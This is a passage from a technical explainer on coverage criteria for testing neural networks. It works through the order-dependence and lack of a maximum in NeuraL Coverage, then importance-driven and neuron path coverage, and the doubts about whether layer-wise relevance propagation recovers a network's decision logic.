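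With the four outputs from the example, running 10 and −10 first gives 100, and the program ignores 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 run first, the variance is 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower for the same four tests. The order 10, 5, −10, −5 gives 72.2. The plain formula gives the same variance in any order. Each version of NLC therefore lacks one of the two properties. The updated version can also give a larger suite a lower score if the added tests run before the old ones.

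Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, using three image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They shuffled each test set 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The table gives the difference as a percentage of the highest score.

| Network design | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
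| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are the extremes of 20 runs, so the typical variation is smaller. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 1% of the average score or less. A tester who always runs the tests in the same order gets the same score every time. The order makes little difference if one suite scores twice as high as another, but on ImageNet a gap of 5% between two suites could be due to the order alone. Coverage can also vary between runs in ordinary software, but only if the tests behave differently from one run to the next.

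Order matters less for a test generator, because it produces inputs one after another and needs only a rule for which ones to keep. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC may be useful for this. But a generator that started with the face and the red car would still discard the clown.

### What the sum leaves out

Yuan and colleagues chose the covariance matrix because it describes the spread of the outputs and how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues point out that much of this information disappears when NLC adds up the entries. They give two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

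```
Matrix 1      Matrix 2
4  1  0       4  0  2
1  4  1       0  4  0
0  1  4       2  0  4
```

In the first layer, the middle neuron is correlated with both of the others, which are not correlated with each other. In the second layer, the first and third neurons are correlated and the middle one is independent. The absolute values add up to 16 for both layers, so each scores 16 ÷ 9 = 1.78.

The sum also counts every covariance twice and every variance once, because the matrix is symmetric. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, 999,000 of the matrix's million entries are covariances.

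Kim and colleagues suggest instead using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs are spread. The determinant is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. It also works better in the clown example. With only the face and the red car, the two activation traces lie on a line, which has no area, so the determinant is zero. Adding the clown raises it to 9.5.

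However, any single number will be the same for some different matrices. A layer of three uncorrelated neurons with variances of 4, 4 and 3.5 also has a determinant of 56. A more practical problem is that the determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. With 1,000 neurons, every suite of up to 1,000 tests would score zero. Kim and colleagues mention the extra computation and concede that the determinant would not fix NLC's other problems. For a layer with one neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it can fall just as NLC can.

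### One layer decides the total

NLC avoids choosing a layer by adding up all of them. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the other layers hardly affected the result. In the small network, the output layer likewise supplied 1 of the total of 1.25.

Kim and colleagues consider a possible defence of this, that deep layers represent more meaningful features and that researchers who have to pick a layer often pick the deepest. They reply that Yuan and colleagues set out to combine information from every layer.

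The size of a layer's outputs can also be arbitrary. If we multiply the weights of the hidden neurons in the small network by 10 and divide the weights of the output neuron by 10, the output *y* stays the same for every input. But the hidden neurons' outputs become ten times as large and their variances a hundred times as large, so the hidden layer's score rises from 0.25 to 25 and NLC rises from 1.25 to 26. Section coverage would not change, because the ranges from the training data would grow by the same factor. NLC can compare two suites on one network, but comparing its values across networks means little unless the layers are first put on a common scale.

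Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each layer, as coverage tools for ordinary software do for each file. This would preserve the information but give up the single ranking, because one suite could score higher on an early layer and another on a late layer, with neither better overall.

### Can a continuous score have a stopping point?

NLC has no maximum. If the two tests on the small network are (100, 0) and (0, 100) instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score rises from 1.25 to 12,500, and larger inputs raise it further. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that coverage for neural networks is not comparable to coverage for programs and that developers should simply make NLC as high as they can. Without a maximum, however, developers cannot tell from the score when they have tested enough. Researchers also cannot use subsumption to rank NLC against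 other criteria, because no suite ever fully satisfies NLC.

Surprise coverage avoids the same problem by using an upper bound and buckets. Testers could do the same with NLC, but that would add the hyperparameters it was designed to avoid. Kim and colleagues suspect that this conflict is general, and ask whether a criterion can work on continuous outputs without hyperparameters or a list of separate regions to cover. They acknowledge that volume-based measures might never decrease and might not depend on order.

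A simple example is the range of a neuron's outputs, the highest minus the lowest. Outputs of 10 and −10 give a range of 20. Adding 5 and −5 leaves it at 20, and adding 12 raises it to 22. To give the score a maximum, one can measure the percentage of the range seen in training that the tests cover. A suite that reaches both ends of that range scores 100%, which is always possible because the training inputs reached them. This score is continuous, never falls as tests are added, does not depend on their order, has a maximum and needs no hyperparameters.

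It is also far too easy to satisfy. Both hidden neurons in the small network ranged from 0 to 4 in training, so the tests (4, 0) and (0, 4) reach 100% coverage without trying anything in between. The range doesn't account for density, which a criterion must consider under the fourth requirement.

This is not just a weakness of the range. Suppose a score depends only on the proportions in which different outputs occur, as the variance does, and never falls when a tester adds tests. Compare a suite in which one test gives 0 and one gives 10 with a suite in which 99 tests give 0 and one gives 10:

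1. The large suite contains the small one, so it must score at least as high.
2. Repeating the small suite 99 times does not change its proportions, so its score stays the same.
3. The repeated suite has 99 tests that give 0 and 99 that give 10. It therefore contains the large suite and must score at least as high.

The two suites must have the same score, even though their densities differ (their variances are 25 and 0.99). The same argument works for any two suites that produce the same set of outputs. A score of this kind therefore cannot be monotonic and also reflect how densely the tests' outputs cluster.

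One alternative is to add up the squared differences from the mean without dividing by the number of tests. This sum never falls as tests are added, and it does not depend on their order. It is 50 for the small suite and 99 for the large one. But running the same suite twice doubles the sum, so a tester can raise the score without trying anything new. Converting a score *s* to *s* ÷ (1 + *s*) would give it an upper limit of 1, but no suite would ever reach that limit, so the tester would still have to decide what value is high enough.

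Another way is to use the density of the training data instead of the density of the tests. This measure is the average distance from each training input's activation trace to the nearest test's trace, so lower is better. Adding a test can never increase the average, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and regions with many training inputs count for more. In the small network, the training traces were (1, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 4). The tests (4, 0) and (0, 4) leave distances of 3, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 1. Adding the test (1, 0) reduces the average to 0.25, but would not have improved the range.

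This average has a best value of zero and needs no threshold or sections, so the properties are compatible. But a suite reaches zero only if it reproduces every training trace. The simplest way to do that is to rerun the training inputs, which tests the network only on examples it has already learned from. A tester who wants to stop earlier must choose an acceptable distance, which is a hyperparameter.

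## Criteria built from explanations of the network's decisions

NeuraL Coverage measures every neuron's activity, even when it doesn't affect the answer. A neuron with no effect on the next layer can raise the score as much as one that determines whether the answer is "cat" or "dog". Several other criteria avoid this by identifying the neurons a prediction depends on and measuring whether tests exercise them. Their designers hope that each obligation will then correspond to part of the network's decision logic, as a branch corresponds to a choice in a program.

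### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Two of these criteria use layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to find the pixels responsible for an image classifier's answer. The method starts with the network's score for the predicted class. It divides this score among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further back, and continues down to the pixels. A neuron's share is its relevance. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, give the rule for one layer, which in words is:

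relevance of neuron *j* = Σₖ (output of *j* × weight from *j* to *k*) ÷ (sum inside *k*) × relevance of *k*

The sum runs over the neurons *k* in the next layer, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For example, suppose neurons A, B and C have outputs of 2, 1 and 3 and feed two further neurons:

```
P = ReLU(A + 2B)
Q = ReLU(C − A)
score = 1.5P + 2Q
```

P is 4 and contributes 6 to the score, and Q is 1 and contributes 2, so the score is 8. These contributions are the relevances of P and Q. A and B each supply 2 of the 4 in P, so each receives half of P's relevance, which is 3. Q is the sum of 3 from C and −2 from A, so C receives 3 ÷ 1 × 2 = 6 from Q, and A receives −2 ÷ 1 × 2 = −4.

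| Neuron | Output | Relevance from P | Relevance from Q | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The relevances add up to 8 in both layers, because the method only redistributes the score. A negative relevance means the neuron provides evidence against the predicted class. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1.5 would count A but not B, although A's overall contribution is negative and B's is positive.

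Relevance also differs from sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when a neuron's output changes slightly. Raising B's output by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while raising C's by 0.1 raises it by 0.2, so the score is more sensitive to B. But C has more relevance because its output is three times as large as B's. Gerasimou and colleagues prefer relevance because they want to know what produced the answer, not which change would alter it.

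### Importance-driven coverage

Gerasimou and colleagues compare a neuron to a function in a program, which receives data from earlier functions, transforms it and passes it on. Their tool, DeepImportance, finds the neurons that matter most and measures coverage as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and add up each neuron's relevance in one layer, usually the last before the output.
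2. Keep the *m* neurons with the highest totals. The experiments mostly used between 6 and 12.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training outputs into clusters of similar values.
4. List every combination of clusters, taking one cluster from each neuron.
5. Assign each test to the combination whose cluster centres are closest to the test's outputs, and divide the number of combinations reached by the total.

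The clusters lie where the training outputs gather, unlike the equal sections of section coverage. DeepImportance also sets the number of clusters for each neuron, using the silhouette index. For each output, let *a* be the average distance to the other outputs in its cluster and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The output's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*), which is close to 1 if the clusters are well separated. The tool uses the number of clusters that gives the highest average silhouette.

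This criterion handles the red-nosed clown better than NeuraL Coverage does. If the training outputs of the "nose" and "red" neurons were close to either 0 or 4, each neuron would have two clusters, giving four combinations. An ordinary face, a red car and a picture with neither feature cover three of them. Adding the clown covers the fourth and raises coverage from 75% to 100%. This requires both neurons to be in the chosen layer and among the *m* most important.

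The list of combinations is fixed and finite, so the score is monotonic, order-independent and bounded. However, some combinations may be infeasible. In the small network from the earlier sections, h1 and h2 each have a low and a high cluster, but no input puts both in the high cluster, so coverage cannot exceed 75%.

The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of neurons. In the experiments, it was between 64 and 486 for six neurons and between 4,096 and 69,984 for twelve. Each test image covers only one combination, so 10,000 images could cover at most 14.3% of the 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the chosen layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations.

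Testers have to choose a layer as well as *m*, which Gerasimou and colleagues describe as the criterion's only hyperparameter. On LeNet-4, with four important neurons, the same test images covered 33.9% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer and 86.0% in the last hidden layer.

### Experiments with important neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues first checked whether DeepImportance selects neurons that matter. They altered the most relevant pixels of each test image and measured how far the outputs of the selected neurons moved, compared with those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The selected neurons' outputs moved further on all five networks. On LeNet-4, the average distance was 4.79 for the selected neurons and 1.09 for the random ones. On Dave-2, a network that steers a car, it was 2.83 and 1.16. However, relevance propagation chose both the pixels and the neurons,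 so the experiment mainly shows that the method is internally consistent.

They then added noisy copies of the images to each test set. One version had noise on the most relevant 2% of pixels, and the other had noise on the same number of random pixels. Importance-driven coverage was higher with noise on relevant pixels in every comparison, while most of the older criteria gave higher coverage with noise on random pixels on all but the simplest network. The differences were small. On LeNet-4 with six neurons, importance-driven coverage was 65.8% with noise on relevant pixels and 64.2% with noise on random pixels, with standard deviations of 2.7 percentage points over five runs.

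Gerasimou and colleagues call the images with noise on relevant pixels "semantically diverse", but a 7 with 15 altered pixels usually still looks like the same 7.

A third experiment added either noisy images or adversarial examples to the original test images. The table gives importance-driven coverage with six neurons. The ranges span the results for four ways of making adversarial examples.

| Network | Original images | With noisy images | With adversarial examples |
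|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 36.3% | 37.9% to 43.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 62.8% to 66.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 49.8% to 51.6% |

The networks classified 97.4% of the noisy images correctly on average, so these images are a useful control for the effect of adding images without adding many errors. Adversarial examples raised coverage more than the noisy images did in every case, but only by a few percentage points. Some attacks had a much larger effect on coverage under other criteria. One attack raised strong-activation coverage on LeNet-5 from 13.8% to 83.2%, while another did not change it.

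### Neuron path coverage

Importance-driven coverage uses one set of important neurons for the whole network. Xie and colleagues instead identify the important neurons in every layer for each prediction, and call them the critical decision path.

To find the path, their program ranks the neurons in each layer by relevance. Starting with the highest-ranked, it keeps neurons with positive relevance until their combined relevance exceeds a chosen share α of the output score. In the worked example, the score is 8, so with α = 0.7 the neurons kept in each layer need a combined relevance above 5.6. C alone is enough in the lower layer and P alone in the upper one, so the critical decision path is C, then P.

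But C has no connection to P. All of C's relevance comes from Q, which is not on the path. The definition selects the most relevant neurons in each layer separately and does not require them to be connected. A critical decision path is therefore a list of important neurons that may not form a route for information through the network.

A large training set produces too many paths to compare one by one, so Xie and colleagues combine similar ones:

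1. Group the training inputs by predicted class.
2. Within each class, sort the paths into *k* clusters according to which neurons they contain.
3. For each neuron in a cluster, calculate the share of the cluster's paths that include it.
4. Keep the neurons whose share exceeds a threshold β. These form the cluster's abstract path.

For example, if a cluster contains ten photographs of cats and β is 0.8, the abstract path includes a neuron that is on nine of the ten paths but excludes one that is on only six. Together, the abstract paths for all classes form what Xie and colleagues call the decision graph.

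The structure-based criterion compares a test's path with every abstract path for the class that the network predicts. It does this layer by layer:

similarity = neurons on both paths ÷ neurons on at least one of the paths

The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets (200 in the experiments), and each bucket is a separate obligation for each layer of each abstract path. With ten classes, four abstract paths per class, five layers and 200 buckets, there are 40,000 obligations. A test can meet at most 20 of them, one for each layer of each of its class's four paths, so full coverage would take at least 2,000 tests.

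The activation-based criterion also uses the size of the neurons' outputs. For each cluster of the predicted class, it finds the training input whose path is most similar to the test input's. It measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the abstract path, again layer by layer, and sorts the distances into buckets up to a fixed maximum. The criterion is similar to surprise coverage, but it considers only the critical neurons and includes every layer.

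The buckets lose some of the information in the paths. Suppose an abstract path contains the critical neurons B and C in one layer. A test whose path contains only B and a test whose path contains only C both have a similarity of 1/2, so they fall into the same bucket. The second test adds nothing to that layer's coverage, even though the two paths share no critical neuron there. In a program, two paths with no branch in common would count as two obligations.

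Many buckets can also be impossible to cover. In this layer of three neurons, the only possible similarities above zero are 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so no suite can cover more than four of the 200 buckets. Wider layers allow more values, but a low score may still be the highest possible.

### Testing the paths by switching neurons off

Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by setting the outputs of all neurons on a path to zero. This changed the prediction in 98.9% of cases on average. They also tried zeroing only the neurons that were not on the path. The table shows the results for the settings they chose.

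| Network and images | Share of neurons on the path | Predictions changed, path off | Predictions changed, all others off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, handwritten digits | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, small colour photographs | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, small colour photographs | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

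The high rates with the path switched off are not very surprising, because the neurons on a path supply most of the score for the predicted class. Without them, another class can easily score higher. Xie and colleagues did not compare this with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also used these results to choose α, which favours the method slightly.

The results with all other neurons switched off are more informative. On the digit network, 87% of the neurons could be off and the answer stayed the same for 98% of the images. (Some of those neurons would have been at zero anyway.)

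The abstract paths passed the same test. Xie and colleagues switched off the neurons on a cluster's abstract path for every training image in that cluster, and between 94.1% and 100% of predictions changed. Switching off all the other neurons instead changed between 1.6% and 4.9% of predictions. This is better evidence for shared decision logic, because the neurons on an abstract path were not selected for one particular image.

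Only some paths depend on a few neurons. Switching off the most relevant fifth of a path's neurons in each layer changed 97.9% of predictions for VGG16 on small colour photographs, but only 9.1% for SADL-2.

Paths were also more alike within a class than between classes. On the digit network, the average similarity was 0.63 for images of the same class and 0.39 for images of different classes. After clustering, it was 0.71 within a cluster and 0.38 between clusters of the same class, so the paths of two clusters of 4s could differ as much as those of a 4 and a 5. One cluster contained 4s that looked like 9s. But clustering groups similar paths by design, and it did not raise the average similarity on the ImageNet classes.

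### Errors, variety of answers and running time

To test sensitivity to errors, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with images the network got wrong. Some of these were ordinary photographs, which they call natural errors, and others were adversarial examples. All suites were the same size, so size cannot explain a higher score.

Both versions of neuron path coverage rose with the number of errors in most cases, and more steadily than the other criteria. Section coverage rose with natural errors but fell with adversarial examples on three networks. However, the published graphs rescale each criterion by its own largest change. They show whether coverage rose or fell, but a rise of 0.1 percentage points can look the same as a rise of 10.

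In another experiment, Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between coverage and output impartiality, which is highest when a suite's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. They generated between 48 and 171 suites of the same size for each of four networks. The table gives the average correlation over the four networks.

| Criterion | Suites of 100 tests | Suites of 500 tests |
|---|---|---|
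| Neuron path, structure-based | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Neuron path, activation-based | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Importance-driven | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| *k*-multisection | −0.27 | 0.53 |

The paper reports 0.60 for the activation-based version with 100 tests, but its figures for the individual networks average 0.30, which is no better than importance-driven coverage. With 500 tests, section coverage does slightly better than the activation-based version.

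The structure-based version is clearly ahead, but part of the correlation follows from its definition. A test can only meet obligations that belong to its predicted class, so with ten classes, a suite whose tests all get the same prediction can't score above 10%. A suite that covers more predicted classes also scores higher on the simple output criterion, which requires one test per class and takes far less computation.

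Computing neuron path coverage for 1,000 tests took 9 to 120 seconds with the structure-based version, depending on the network, and 10 to 203 seconds with the activation-based one. Importance-driven coverage took 1 to 13 seconds, and distance-based surprise coverage took 60 to 173. These times exclude preparation, which for neuron path coverage means extracting a path for every training input.

All the results for neuron path coverage come from the researchers who proposed it, including the comparison with importance-driven coverage. For that comparison, they used their own version of DeepImportance because the original worked with different software, and they acknowledge that the two versions may not match exactly. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reviews neuron path coverage with other criteria and reports that using such criteria to decide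 which tests to run first is ineffective and usually slow, but this finding is about the criteria as a group.

Xie and colleagues think that no single coverage criterion is best, for neural networks or for ordinary software. They think the main advantage of their own criterion, neuron path coverage, is its clear relationship to the network's decisions.

### How far the analogy with control flow and data flow holds

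Xie and colleagues compare the neurons on a critical path to a program's control flow, and the sizes of their outputs to its data flow. Two of their findings support the comparison with control flow. Predictions depend on the neurons on the path, and inputs with different predictions tend to have different paths.

The analogy with program paths is weaker in how a path is determined. A program's conditions select its path as it runs, whereas a network computes every neuron and relevance propagation then traces the path backwards from the output. The tester decides how many neurons the path includes by choosing α. With α = 1, the paths on the ImageNet network contained 98.8% of its neurons, and paths for different classes were 97.9% alike.

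Path coverage can reveal gaps in testing because a program's code contains paths that nobody has tried. The decision graph contains only paths that training inputs produced, so it does not list unfamiliar paths in advance, although a test with such a path can reach a low-similarity bucket.

The comparison with data flow is even looser, because the activation-based criterion has no counterpart to the pairs of assignment and use in all-uses coverage. It only measures how much a set of outputs differs from the outputs for a training input.

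Tracing the decision through the network also doesn't reveal a rule that the network never learned. For (8, 5), which the small network gets wrong, relevance propagation assigns 8 to x1, −5 to x2 and 3 to h1. For (3, 0), where A is correct, it assigns 3 to x1, 0 to x2 and 3 to h1. With α = 0.8, the critical decision path consists of x1 and h1 for both inputs, so the structure-based criterion treats the two tests as identical.

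Xie and colleagues limit their method, neuron path coverage, to classification, partly because they believe relevance propagation does not work for networks that output a number. But Gerasimou and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a network that outputs a steering angle. The bigger obstacle seems to be that neuron path coverage groups paths by class, and a steering angle has no classes.

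### Covering the influence of one neuron on another

Higher relevance can come with a smaller effect on the score. In the worked example, C has twice the relevance of B, but setting C to zero lowers the score from 8 to 6, while setting B to zero lowers it to 5. Q cannot fall below zero, so removing C lowers the score only by the amount Q had contributed.

Correlation can also mislead. NeuraL Coverage counts the negative correlation between h1 and h2 in the small network, but neither neuron influences the other. They are correlated because both respond to x1 and x2.

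Ji, Ma and colleagues, in *CC*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, propose causality-aware coverage to deal with such cases. They object that earlier criteria do not represent how one neuron influences later ones, or how neurons jointly produce a prediction. As Ji, in *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, describes it, the method has three stages:

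1. Represent the network as a causal graph, with neurons as points and influences as arrows between them.
2. Infer which neurons influence which.
3. Measure how well a test suite exercises the inferred relationships.

In the small network, a correct causal graph would have arrows from the inputs to h1 and h2, and from h1 and h2 to *y*, but none between h1 and h2. An obligation about an arrow resembles one in all-uses coverage, because both concern one part of a system affecting another. It also resembles an obligation about a neuron pair in the MC/DC-style criteria, except that the causal graph is meant to keep only pairs in which one member really influences the other.

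Inferring the arrows is difficult in a large network. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have a million possible pairs, and standard causal inference has both theoretical and practical problems. Ji and colleagues therefore use shortcuts based on knowledge of how neural networks work. A test suite's score depends on the quality of the inferred graph as well as on the tests. If the method misses an influence, the criterion does not require a test for it.

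Ji and colleagues evaluated the criterion on varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that someone has trained the network to respond to. They report that it outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with moderate overhead. They developed the criterion themselves, and in their summary they do not name the earlier criteria or give the size of the improvement.

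*Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems* (Shi, Yin and Shi, 2025) takes another approach to how activity moves through a network. In a Markov model, a system moves between states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. This assumption partly suits a simple layered network, because each layer's outputs depend only on those of the layer before. It can fail when a single state groups many different activations, because two inputs in that state may behave differently in the next layer for reasons the state does not record.

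For ordinary software, testers can use a model of the program to list its states and the transitions between them, then check which ones their tests reach. Shi and colleagues argue that the increasingly varied behaviour of neural networks is hard to interpret with existing criteria. The case for their alternative also rests on their own work.

Other recent work uses explanations to generate tests. *DeepCNP* guides its test generator by aligning critical neuron paths, and reports finding many more defects and generating tests more efficiently than earlier methods. It also claims to be the first to test all of a model's decision logic. This claim is much stronger, because supporting it requires a complete list of the decision logic to compare the tests with.

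In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues give a more practical reason for looking beyond existing criteria. They note that a few tests are enough to reach full coverage under some of them, and that adding more tests after that does not consistently improve the model. Structure-based neuron path coverage with 40,000 obligations does not reach full coverage so quickly, but the tester cannot tell how many of those obligations are possible to meet.

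## What interpretability offers and what it costs

Xie and colleagues see interpretability as the main advantage of neuron path coverage, but they use the word in two senses. They explain it as "easily understandable", and they also call their criterion interpretable because it identifies the neurons that contribute most to a decision. The two claims need separate evidence, because a neuron can contribute a lot without anyone understanding what it responds to.

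### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A criterion has usable gaps if its score is a percentage and a tester can list what is missing. Its units have influence if the network's output depends on them, and meaning if people recognise what they stand for, such as noses or snow. Branch coverage in the bus-fare program meets all three conditions. If no test takes the false branch of "if luggage", the tester knows to add one that does. That branch affects the fare and stands for passengers without luggage.

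Network criteria offer some of these things without the others:

| Criterion | Usable gaps | Influence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yes, a list of inactive neurons | Not checked | No |
| Surprise coverage | Partly, a list of empty buckets | Not checked | Partly, distance from the training data |
| NeuraL Coverage | No | Not checked | No |
| Neuron path coverage | Partly, a list of empty buckets | Yes, for the path as a whole | Partly, through the images in a cluster |

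Neuron coverage lets testers trace each gap in testing to a specific neuron. DNNCov, a tool by Usman and colleagues, draws the network and colours its neurons from white (least covered) to red (most covered), so that testers can find poorly tested areas. But they can't tell from a white neuron what kind of photograph to take.

The gaps in surprise coverage and neuron path coverage are harder to interpret. With the usual settings, a gap in surprise coverage might be that no test has a surprise between 0.400 and 0.402. A gap in neuron path coverage might be that no image classified as a 4 has a similarity between 0.400 and 0.405 to the second abstract path in layer 3, though the tester can at least look at the training images used to build that path. NeuraL Coverage has no list of obligations, so a tester can't identify specific gaps.

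A criterion can also be meaningful and reveal usable gaps without measuring influence. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures whether tests cover the requirements written in a prompt. A language model calculates how unpredictable a test is given the whole prompt, then recalculates with extra attention on one requirement. If the unpredictability falls by more than a set amount, the test counts as covering that requirement. If a prompt for the bus-fare program said that pensioners pay half, that rule could appear on the list of gaps even if the code had no branch for pensioners. The list is easy to read, but its accuracy depends on the language model's calculation.

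### The argument for interpretable criteria

The case for building a criterion on explanations has four premises:

1. A network's errors lie in its decision logic.
2. The explanation method recovers that logic.
3. Tests that cover more of the logic expose more errors.
4. An uncovered item tells the tester what to try next.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) relies on the first premise when it calls for a guarantee that tests exercise every part of a network's internal decision-making structure. Xie and colleagues argue for the premise by analogy with ordinary software, where faults lie at particular places in the control flow and data flow. They divide a network's errors into unknown logic, where an input's path is unlike any path from the training data, and incorrect logic, where the path is familiar but wrong for the input, as when an image of a dog has a path typical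 of cats.

Their criterion handles incorrect logic poorly. If the network classifies the dog as a cat, the criterion compares the image's path only with the abstract paths for cats. If that path is typical for a cat, it falls into buckets that ordinary cat photographs have probably filled already, so coverage may not rise at all even though the test has exposed an error.

Networks also make some errors because they never learned something, as with the small network, which had no rule for sums above 10. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the possibility that a test set with high neuron coverage shares the biases of the training set. Abstract paths could have the same problem, because they all come from training images.

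### Does relevance propagation recover the decision?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check of explanation methods in 2018. The tester replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and sees whether the explanation changes. The last layer determines the answer, so an explanation that stays the same cannot faithfully explain that answer.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied this check to methods that send relevance backwards by special rules. They used three image classifiers and 200 images for each result. DeepLIFT was the only method tested that passed. Common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation failed. On the classifier VGG-16, one version highlighted almost exactly the same pixels in a photograph to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

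The cause is a rule that passes back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly behind it and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all its relevance on one neuron, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all its relevance on the other. The cat explanation is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.02 to 49.98 after five. The dog explanation is the mirror image, so by then the two are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such layers converge in this way under fairly general conditions.

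The proof does not cover every version of relevance propagation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes relevance propagation as a family of rules and says researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer. The plain rule, which importance-driven coverage uses, keeps negative contributions and does not converge. In ordinary ReLU networks, the relevance it assigns to each input is the input's value times the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with that input.

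Xie and colleagues do not name their rule. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), an early version of the paper that introduced NeuraL Coverage, describes Xie and colleagues as using gradients to identify critical neurons, which would fit the plain rule.

The choice of rule can change the critical decision path completely. Take again the network with neurons A, B and C, whose outputs are 2, 1 and 3:

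```
P = ReLU(A + 2B)
Q = ReLU(C − A)
score = 1.5P + 2Q
```

As before, P contributes 6 to the score of 8 and Q contributes 2. The positive-only rule gives all of Q's relevance to C, so A no longer loses any. The last column lists the neurons on the path when their combined relevance must exceed 70% of the score.

| Rule | A | B | C | Neurons on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1 | 3 | 6 | C |
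| Positive-only | 3 | 3 | 2 | A and B |

The two rules select completely different neurons in this layer. A test that covers a new path under one rule might not cover a new one under the other.

Explanation methods of different kinds also often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found frequent disagreement among six methods across four datasets and eight models. In interviews, 84% of practitioners reported encountering such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, though methods that agree can still both be wrong.

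*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) adds that relevance propagation can explain two networks differently even though they give the same output for every input. This matters less for coverage than for explanation, because branch coverage can also change when a programmer rewrites a program without changing what it does.

Supporters of relevance propagation have several replies. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes a competitive version, in which a pixel with positive relevance counts towards "cat" only if its relevance for "cat" is at least as high as for any other class, so a pixel with a relevance of 3 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" does not count towards "cat". Researchers also dispute the randomisation checks, as in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

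The most relevant reply to the criticisms is that relevance propagation has given faithful results for intermediate neurons, according to work cited in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Path coverage depends on those neurons, whereas many of the criticisms concern pixel maps. The convergence problem is also worst far from the output, so it should affect a path's last layers least.

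### What masking can establish

When Xie and colleagues masked a path (switched off its neurons), almost every prediction changed, while masking the neurons outside it changed few. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map because it measures what the network does. It supports the claim that the paths influence predictions, but it is less clear that masking can identify the network's decision logic.

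In the network with neurons A, B and C, both rules also put P on the path, so the full path is C and P under the plain rule, and A, B and P under the positive-only rule. If a path is good, the score should be low when the neurons on it are off and high when all the other neurons are off.

| Path | Score with the path off | Score with everything else off |
|---|---|---|
| C and P | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and P | 6 | 6 |

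Each path does well on only one half of the test. Masking C and P removes the whole score, but they cannot produce any score by themselves because C has no connection to P. The other path can produce 6 of the 8 points alone, but the network still reaches 6 without it.

The networks Xie and colleagues tested mostly did well on both halves, so real paths need not have this conflict. Even then, another set of neurons might do equally well. Masking can also put a network into a state that no real image would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it classifies photographs.

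### From coverage to errors, and from gaps to tests

Even a perfect explanation of a model's logic would not guarantee that covering more of that logic exposes more errors. A test can exercise faulty logic without revealing the fault, just as it can run a faulty line of code and still produce the right output. Xie and colleagues found that coverage rose when they added known errors to a test suite, but this does not show that raising coverage will reveal unknown errors.

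Whether a coverage gap leads to a useful test depends on who or what has to act on it. A test generator needs only a neuron's location and a way to search for inputs that activate it, such as the linear programming that Sun and colleagues used. A person deciding which photographs to collect needs to know what the missing ones should show, so "neuron 37 in layer 4" is hardly better than no explanation, even if masking has shown that the neuron is decisive.

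### Sparse autoencoder features as units of coverage

One way to give the units meaning is to replace neurons with features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Its training minimises

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list)

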